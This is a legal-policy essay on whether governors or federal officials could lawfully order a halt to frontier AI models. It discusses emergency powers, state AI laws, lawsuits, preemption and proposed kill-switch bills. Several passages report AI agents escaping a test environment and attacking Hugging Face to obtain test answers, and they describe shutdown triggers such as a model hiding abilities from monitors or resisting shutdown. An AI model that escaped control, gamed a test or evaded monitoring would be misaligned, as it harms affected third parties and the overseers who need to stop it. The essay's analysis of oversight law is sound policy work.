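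The developer could also point to New York's permit law, which generally gives the Department of Environmental Conservation 15 days to decide whether an application is complete. If the department misses the deadline, the application counts as complete, and a governor can't change that by telling the department to ignore the deadline. But the state has a reasonable answer, because an application isn't complete under New York's rules until the department has dealt with the project's environmental review, which can take many months for a large data center. The department could probably delay most projects for some time without breaking the law, but it would be harder to justify delaying them all for a year or more, whatever their individual merits.

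Hochul could have suspended the deadline openly by declaring an emergency, but she would have had to justify treating a backlog of construction projects as a disaster.

### The legislature's bill, and a veto in Maine

A moratorium passed by the legislature would not depend on the governor's authority to impose one. New York's legislature approved one on June 4, 2026, as part of the Responsible Data Center Development Act.

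The bill would stop new state permits for one year for data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). It therefore covers many projects too small for Hochul's order. It also includes labor protections and separate electricity and water rates for data centers, according to its Senate sponsor's announcement, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (New York State Senate). Officials would have up to 18 months to finish an environmental report, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, so the moratorium could expire six months before the report is done. Hochul's order avoids that gap because its pause ends when the study ends.

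Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the bill when she issued the order, according to PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026). In a lawsuit over the order, the state could cite the legislature's vote as evidence that lawmakers wanted a pause. A developer could reply that the unsigned bill was not law and that Hochul had replaced the legislature's rules with her own.

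In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centers, covering those of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills accepted the case for a pause but vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project planned at a former paper mill in Jay, where the mill's closure had cost many jobs.

### Withholding a permit and closing a running business

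A state has a much stronger legal position when it withholds a permit than when it closes a business. The Constitution's due process guarantee protects property that someone already has, and an applicant usually has no property right in a permit that officials are free to refuse. An owner who has built something in reliance on a permit does have such a right.

Revoking a permit after a developer has spent heavily on a project can expose a government to damages. In the 1980s the town of Orangetown, New York, gave a developer a permit for a large industrial building, then revoked it after residents complained. By then the developer had spent more than $4 million on the project. In *Town of Orangetown v. Magee* (1996), the state's highest court restored the permit and upheld an award of more than $5 million in damages. It found that the developer had acquired a vested right to finish the building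 and that the town had revoked the permit for political reasons. A governor responding to a real danger would have a better justification than Orangetown did, but the owner of a finished AI data center might have spent billions.

Withholding a permit is also easier to enforce than ordering a shutdown. The developer has to persuade officials or a judge before it can legally build, and lenders are unlikely to finance construction without the permit. If a governor orders a running data center to stop and the owner refuses, the state has to respond. Alameda County was in that position when Tesla restarted its factory in 2020, and it chose to negotiate with the company.

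A permit moratorium takes effect slowly. A large data center takes a year or more to build, so a pause that began in July 2026 affects how much computing power New York has in 2027 and later. Companies can also build in other states. Neither problem matters much if the aim is to protect New York's grid and water, since a data center in Ohio uses neither. But a moratorium would be nearly useless against a model that was already dangerous.

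Executive Order 62 is therefore weak precedent for a halt order, but it shows that a governor was willing to slow a politically powerful industry statewide, just after the legislature voted to go further.

### What the new AI laws give emergency officials

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a frontier AI developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

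The Office of Emergency Services coordinates the state's response to disasters and advises the governor on when to proclaim an emergency, so its staff could use a developer's report as the factual basis for a proclamation. The office may pass reports to the governor. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so a developer has less reason to fear that its rivals will read them.

SB 53 does not let California's Office of Emergency Services order AI developers to stop work. The office can't inspect a data center, demand a pause in training or block a model's release. A developer that fails to report, or that breaks its own published safety plan, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The state would have to find the authority for a halt in another law.

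SB 53's definition of an incident also leaves gaps. A developer that loses control of a model, or has one stolen, must report it only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A large cyberattack by escaped AI agents might therefore not require a report if nobody got hurt.

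New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, so they will not automatically reach emergency managers. The version legislators first passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill, and the final law drops that ban. Like SB 53, it relies on disclosure and fines and gives no official the power to order a halt.

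An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, came closer. Before training one of the most expensive models, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who were training such models. Developers would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure that depended on the model.

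The bill left the decision to shut down a model to the developer, not the governor, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction if a violation had caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their cost and size, when a smaller model used for something risky could be just as dangerous.

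SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have made a halt order more practical. A governor can order a company to stop running a model, but the order accomplishes little if the company doesn't know where all the copies are or can't turn them off without also cutting off a hospital. The bill would have required developers to solve these problems in advance. SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no such requirement.

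### California sues OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

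OpenAI told California Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

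OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge and that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI. He said the company had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

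OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. No governor could have ordered a halt while the agents were active, because nobody who could have alerted the governor knew about them. A deadline for reporting incidents would not have helped either, because the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the problem. Monitoring that detected the agents immediately would have helped more than any emergency power.

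The state argues that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by a whole community or a large number of people. States have long used nuisance law against polluters and dangerous buildings. Using it against AI testing is new, and OpenAI could argue that one attack on one company did not affect the general public. Bonta's answer in the complaint is that a future loss of control could endanger almost anything connected to the internet.

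The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the cause of the nuisance. It also seeks the profits OpenAI made from those practices, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts sometimes count every misleading message to the public. A California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties on that basis in 2022, in a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants. OpenAI's assurances about safety reached far more people than Johnson & Johnson's brochures about the surgery did.

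The request for an order to abate the nuisance is the part most like a halt order. Bonta's complaint is about testing without adequate safeguards, so the obvious remedy is to require better ones. But a judge who thought OpenAI couldn't test a model safely could forbid the tests until the company made the changes the judge required.

Other states have also sued OpenAI, mostly over how its chatbot affects users. Florida, for example, asked a court in June 2026 to stop the company from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Such an order would make OpenAI change one practice, but the company could keep running the model.

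### An injunction compared with a governor's order

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. In California, it differs from a governor's halt order in several ways:

| | Governor's halt order | Injunction under the Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The governor | The attorney general and some local prosecutors; private parties in limited cases |
| What the state must show | An emergency, even if the company broke no law | A violation of law, even if there is no emergency |
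| Earliest effect | Immediately | About a day for a temporary order; weeks or months for a preliminary injunction |
| When it ends | When the emergency does | When the judge decides; it can be permanent |
| Penalty for defying it | Up to $1,000 and six months in jail | Up to $6,000 per violation, or per day if it continues, plus punishment for contempt of court |

The attorney general's route avoids most of the arguments that businesses used against the 2020 closures. It doesn't depend on whether an AI accident fits a definition of emergency written for disasters like floods, or whether the legislature gave the governor too much power. The company also gets a hearing, normally before the order takes effect, which answers much of the due process objection. California's voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so either can act if the other won't.

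Courts also make it somewhat easier for the state to get an injunction. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county wanted to stop a company from dumping certain waste at a disposal site in violation of its permit. The California Supreme Court held that when a law specifically allows the government to seek an injunction, and the government shows that it will probably win, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and a frontier developer facing a long halt to its main business would probably try to show this.

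The main weakness of an injunction is delay. In May 2020 California sued Uber and Lyft under the Unfair Competition Law for treating their drivers as contractors instead of employees. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in August, but the companies threatened to suspend service in the state, and an appeals court put the order on hold. The appeals court upheld the injunction in October. Less than two weeks later, voters approved a ballot measure, backed by Uber and Lyft, that let the companies keep treating drivers as contractors, and the injunction never took effect.

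The OpenAI case has also moved slowly for an emergency. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September, about two months after the attack, and sued two months after that. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and resumed on October 1, more than six weeks before the state sued, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

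The attorney general could move faster by asking for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within about a day if waiting for a full hearing would cause serious harm. The state would need its evidence ready, and a judge would probably hesitate to stop a major company's work over a disputed safety test. A governor's order would also be weakest in roughly that situation.

In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm and "must be stopped". Private plaintiffs have a harder task than the state because, since 2004, they have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The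 nonprofits may argue that they had to spend money responding to the companies' conduct, an argument California courts sometimes accept.

A governor and an attorney general who agreed could combine the two approaches. The governor would order a halt lasting a week or two, and the attorney general would use that time to ask a judge for an injunction. The governor's order would then need to survive only briefly, and a judge who had heard both sides would decide whether the halt should continue. This would work best when the developer had probably broken the law. If the developer of a dangerous model had followed every rule, the attorney general might have only the nuisance claim.

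## Could federal law block a governor's halt order?

As of December 2026, no federal law clearly forbids a governor from halting an AI system. Congress has not barred states from regulating AI safety, and a president cannot do so alone. A frontier developer could still argue that the order burdened interstate commerce too heavily, and the federal government could step in to protect its own use of the model. Both objections would be strongest against an order that cut off every customer in the country.

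Governors who closed shops in 2020 met little resistance from the federal government. On April 13 President Donald Trump said his authority over reopening the economy was "total", but three days later he issued guidelines that left the decision to governors. The Justice Department supported some lawsuits against state restrictions. The clearest federal intervention came after outbreaks shut several large slaughterhouses. Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, and told the agriculture secretary to keep such plants running.

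The Trump administration would have far more reason to fight an order halting frontier AI than it had to fight the closure of a salon or gym, which affects only its neighborhood. Like the few slaughterhouses that supply much of the country, a handful of frontier AI companies serve customers in every state. Those customers include federal agencies, and the administration regards the companies' success as a matter of national security.

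### Why an executive order is not enough

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so federal law can displace, or "preempt," a state rule. Congress can do this expressly by writing a ban on state rules into a statute. Courts also find preemption when a company cannot obey both the state and federal rules, when a state rule obstructs the purpose of a federal one, or when Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left the states no room. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only if a statute gives them the authority.

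A president's policy does not override a governor's order on its own. In 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an international court's ruling about Mexican citizens on death row. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that Bush's memorandum did not bind the state. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* applies the same principle to AI. It argues that the Justice Department can sue a state but cannot use the lawsuit to impose a ban that Congress never passed.

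Foreign policy is a partial exception. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court blocked a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments. Federal lawyers might argue that halting an American developer would help China, but a general wish to stay ahead of a rival is much weaker evidence of a conflict than the formal agreements in *Garamendi*.

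### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which seeks a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal officials several ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general must create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
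- The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allows, deny those states some of the money left over from a broadband program.
- Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal consumer law preempts state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
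- White House advisers must draft a bill to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy.

A year later, these efforts had not produced a court ruling that struck down a state AI law. The Justice Department announced the task force in January 2026. In April it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI Act, the only state law the order had criticized by name, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the department argued under the Equal Protection Clause that Colorado's rules against algorithmic discrimination would themselves compel discrimination. When the department announced that it had joined the lawsuit, it did not mention the task force, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

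Colorado replaced the law in May, before a judge ruled. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts this dispute and notes that none of the administration's actions was a statute.

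The order might therefore have discouraged a state from passing an AI law, but it would do little to stop a governor in an emergency. A governor facing an attack on the power grid would have little reason to worry about losing broadband money months later. The FTC's theory concerns laws that make a model give false answers, whereas a halt order would stop the model from answering.

Trump's order allows the task force to challenge state laws that Commerce has not identified. The task force could therefore act faster than in the process described by JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, in which Commerce refers a state law, the Justice Department sues and a judge grants an injunction. Its lawyers could ask a federal judge to block a halt order on the day a governor signed it, provided they had a legal argument that did not depend on Trump's order.

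### The bills in Congress

Congress came closest to preempting state AI laws in 2025, when the House passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The main proposals of 2026 are narrower.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner on a preemption bill, according to the legal research group LawAI, and Trahan attributed her support to the announced cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The draft would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how companies deploy, distribute, offer or use the models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation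 Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

Under that draft, a governor could more easily stop a company from running a finished model than from training a new one. But an order to pause training is easier to defend under free speech law than an order to stop running a model.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and referrals to two House committees. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but an order to switch off a model falls outside those areas.

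The preemption language could still change. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal bill does and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which laws are more protective. Even a halt order could be disputed, because a developer could argue that disconnecting hospitals and cybersecurity teams makes the public less safe. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

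### Would a halt order count as "generally applicable"?

Both 2026 proposals spare "generally applicable" state laws, which govern everyone's conduct whether or not AI is involved. Fraud law, for example, forbids lying to customers about a product, whether it's a chatbot or a car. The failed 2025 moratorium had a similar exception.

A governor would argue that an emergency statute is a very general law, and that using it against one AI company does not make it an AI law. California's statute covers fires and floods and never mentions AI. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.* (1991), which allowed a man to sue a newspaper for breaking its promise to keep his name secret. The rule about promises applied to everyone, even though he was enforcing it against the press.

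The developer would ask the judge to look at the order instead of the statute. Fraud law specifies in advance what companies must not do, but an emergency statute forbids very little until a governor writes an order, and this order would bar one company from running one AI model. If the exception covered it, a governor could write a code of AI regulation under the emergency statute and escape preemption. The developer might cite *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), a religious-freedom case in which the Supreme Court held that a rule is not generally applicable if officials can grant exemptions case by case. *Fulton* does not control what "generally applicable" means in a preemption statute, but California's governor has this kind of discretion.

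Neither argument holds in every case. If a governor stopped a model because it was attacking an electric utility, the order would resemble one closing a chemical plant leaking gas, and a court could reasonably treat it as general law. An order that halted every model trained above a certain computing threshold would look much more like AI regulation. Adding conditions could also weaken the governor's case. If the company could restart only after an outside audit, for instance, the order would impose an auditing duty, which the FRONTIER Act would bar states from doing.

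Federal law might block even an order that fit the exception if the order conflicted with a specific federal decision. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit that would have penalized Honda for not choosing airbags, because a federal safety rule had let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Court did so even though the statute contained a clause preserving such suits. A developer could cite *Geier* if federal officials had examined its model under a new statute and deliberately allowed it to keep running.

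A governor who closed a data center to protect the electricity grid would have a stronger case. In the 2025 executive order, the president told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants, even though federal law controls nuclear safety, because the state was worried about the cost of storing waste, not about radiation. If Congress took over AI safety in the same way, New York's permit moratorium could survive, since its reasons concern power and water. A governor who ordered a halt because of what a model might do could not use that defense.

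### One state's order and fifty states' customers

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too much, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. A state law that favors local businesses over outside competitors is almost always invalid, so a governor could not halt out-of-state developers while sparing an equally dangerous local one.

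Under *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970), a state rule that treats everyone alike is invalid only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. That case also concerned an order against a single company. An Arizona official told a cantaloupe grower to pack its melons in Arizona instead of at its plant 31 miles away in California, so that buyers would know where the fruit came from. The grower would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new packing plant. The Supreme Court decided that improving the reputation of Arizona melons did not justify that burden.

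*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. They split 5–4 over the balancing test, and the majority dismissed the producers' claim. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, thought judges had no sensible way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. But six justices still supported some form of balancing, so a developer could challenge a halt order on that basis.

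*Ross* would help a governor most if the order stopped a training run in a data center inside the state. States have always been able to close a dangerous factory, even if it ships its products everywhere. The unfinished model might have served people in other states, but the governor would be regulating only what happens in a local building.

An order to stop running a finished model is more vulnerable. Harvard Law Review's essay on preemption defends state AI laws partly by arguing that companies can now follow different rules in different places. In 1997 a federal judge struck down a New York law on sexual material online because publishers could not tell where their readers were. By 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law against a free speech challenge, websites could locate users and change what each one saw. The essay argues that one state's rules therefore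 no longer force a company to change its service nationwide. But a complete halt would, because a California order to shut down a model on every server would also cut off a hospital in Ohio, even if the company could tell where each user was.

The governor could instead order the developer to block users in California. That order would raise few interstate problems, but it would often be useless. A person in Nevada could still ask the model for help making a virus, and AI agents running on servers in Virginia could still attack a California utility.

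The developer's best precedent is *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). An Illinois law let a state official block an offer to buy a company's shares, even from shareholders in other states. The Supreme Court struck it down under the balancing test, partly because a single official could stop a nationwide transaction. A governor's halt order would have a similar reach, but its local benefit could be much larger. Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere, while a governor responding to a blackout would be protecting the state's own residents.

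Courts usually respect a state's judgment about safety, but they look at the evidence. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways Corp.* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on most 65-foot double-trailer trucks after trial evidence showed that they were about as safe as the shorter trucks Iowa allowed. A governor with proof of an attack would therefore probably survive the balancing test, particularly if the halt was short. A governor relying on one disputed safety test might not, because the halt would certainly burden customers across the country for an uncertain benefit to the state.

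If a developer has no offices or servers in a state, the governor would have little basis for doing more than protecting the state's residents and networks.

### Work for federal agencies

States may not regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress clearly allows it. This rule, called intergovernmental immunity, goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank. A governor could not order the Department of Energy to shut down a model on its own computers, or send state police into a military base to shut one down.

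Private companies that work for the federal government have less protection from state law than the government itself. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court let a state impose labeling and reporting rules on companies that sold liquor to military bases, even though the rules made the liquor more expensive. Selling to a federal agency does not by itself make an AI company immune from state law.

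But a state may not use its power over a contractor to control what the federal government itself does. In 2019 California banned private immigration detention centers, which provided most of the federal government's detention space in the state. A federal appeals court ruled against the ban in *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), reasoning that it would let California override the federal government's choice of how to hold detainees. The decision matters because the court's territory includes California. If a halt order prevented a developer from running a model for the military, federal lawyers would say that the governor was also overriding a federal choice.

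The governor could reduce this risk by letting the developer keep running the model for federal agencies on separate servers. The halt would still protect against members of the public using the model for help with weapons, but not against the developer losing control of the model, since the copy serving an agency might be just as dangerous as any other.

The president could also try to override the governor with the Defense Production Act. The act lets the government require a company to put national defense contracts ahead of its other work, and it protects the company from penalties for complying. Unlike Trump's order against state AI laws, such a demand would rest on a statute. A developer with conflicting instructions from California and the federal government would have strong grounds for obeying the federal government, at least as far as the contract required. It could not use the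 contract to justify continuing to serve its other customers.

### The directive that stopped two models

In June 2026 the federal government used an export law to cause the frontier developer Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Fable was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected security teams and infrastructure companies could use, but it had filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has handled stopping machines, from escalators to AI agents, describes this arrangement.

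On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Officials believed somebody had found a way around Fable's filters. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the need for the suspension. It said the method was essentially to ask Fable to read code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

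The legal basis for the directive was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about foreign military intelligence. That rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the directive covered foreigners from every country. Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export.

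Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The concern is real, but the essay compares it with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version customers run, yet under the rules, showing that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive.

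Commerce relaxed the controls on Mythos for some trusted partners on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable returned on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026).

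Neither issuing the directive nor lifting it would have prevented a governor from issuing a separate halt order, because a decision to let foreigners use a model is not a finding that the model is safe for Americans. But a judge would still want to know why the governor disagreed with federal experts who had just examined the model.

Export controls are a poor substitute for a halt order when the danger is domestic. The directive stopped Fable for Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company that checked its customers' citizenship could have kept most of its American business, and a team of American engineers could have continued training the next model.

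### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14,409

Ten days before the Anthropic directive, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which relied on cooperation. It tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Section 3(c) of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) says that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new models.

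The order gives federal officials no power to halt a model and does not preempt state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the system could have gaps if major developers refuse to take part. But developers do have reasons to cooperate. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request, although it objected.

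Federal testing could help a governor by revealing a danger that state officials would not find. But the order provides for sharing results with AI developers and researchers, and does not mention governors. A governor who learned of a classified result might still be unable to present it to a state judge, which would be a serious problem if the developer disputed the danger.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

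In July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed giving the federal government explicit power to stop AI systems. His *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would cover systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Academic and other non-commercial services would be exempt. The secretary of homeland security could revise these definitions every year through CISA, the agency that issued the 2020 list of essential workers.

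Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off particular users and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The secretary could order a company to act after finding that one of four things had happened outside a structured test:

- The system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
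- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

The order would have to be proportionate, so the secretary might slow a system down or block some users instead of stopping it. The company would have to preserve the model and its activity records, warn customers where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, which federal officials would then verify.

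The FRONTIER Act contains a different emergency power, for dangers that have not yet caused harm. BillTrack50 reports that the bill would give this power to the secretary of commerce, and a July summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes its provisions for hearings, court review and penalties.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of homeland security, through CISA | Secretary of commerce |
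| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Can it stop training? | Unclear | Yes |
| Company's first appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours; the order stays in force | Expedited hearing at which the secretary must justify the order |
| Court review | Federal appeals court in Washington | Federal trial court in Washington, then the appeals court |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; criminal charges if willful |
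| State law | No preemption clause and no clause protecting state powers | Bars some new duties on developers; spares generally applicable laws |

The penalties in both bills are thousands of times higher than the $1,000 fine for disobeying California's governor. A federal order would also cover the developer's servers in every state and avoid the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits only states. If Congress passed either bill and officials were willing to use it, a governor would seldom need to act alone.

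A governor might still need to act where the federal power had a gap. Under Lieu's bill, the secretary could not act on a prediction, and a model still in training might not count as one that the company offers to others. The exception for structured tests could also leave a gap. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face, and the company might argue that everything they did was part of the test. The better reading is that the test ended when they escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment.

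Lieu's bill mentions state law only to exempt companies' submissions from state public-records requests. Because it has no preemption clause, a governor's order would probably stand unless it interfered with a federal one. For example, if a governor had a data center's power cut, the company might lose records that the secretary had told it to preserve. If the secretary decided that slowing a model down was enough, the developer could use *Geier* to argue that a complete halt defeated the federal decision. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency power the only way for a "federal actor" to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. That wording suggests its sponsors did not mean to exclude governors, though a developer might still argue that such a detailed federal procedure left no room for a faster state one.

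Lieu's requirement that companies be able to stop their systems would also help governors, as the one in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have. Perez used two AI models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. For AI agents, when a stop was possible but did not happen, the technical means were usually missing rather than the legal authority.

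## Where does the comparison between closing shops and halting AI break down?

If lawful, an order to halt an AI model would be easier for a governor to carry out than the 2020 closure orders, because only a few companies would have to obey and their engineers could do so within hours. But the order's scope and duration would be harder to set. The model might be running in several states at once, its developer would hold most of the evidence of danger, and officials would have no agreed way to tell when the model could safely restart.

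| | Closing shops in 2020 | Halting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | Hundreds of thousands of businesses in a large state | One developer, or a handful |
| Location | Where the customers are | Offices in one state, servers in several |
| Evidence | Public counts of cases and deaths | Mostly the developer's own logs and test results |
| Speed needed | Days | Hours during an attack, longer for a training run |
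| Side effects | Lost income, mostly within the state | Lost service for customers everywhere, possibly including hospitals |
| Condition for reopening | Falling case numbers | No agreed measure |

### Why AI could be easier to halt

A halt on frontier AI would involve far fewer companies than the COVID-19 business closures did. A governor's lawyers could phone every frontier developer in a morning, whereas Pennsylvania alone received tens of thousands of requests for a waiver from its closure order.

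The developers' largest sites are also hard to hide, while a barber whose shop is closed can still cut hair in a kitchen. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers.

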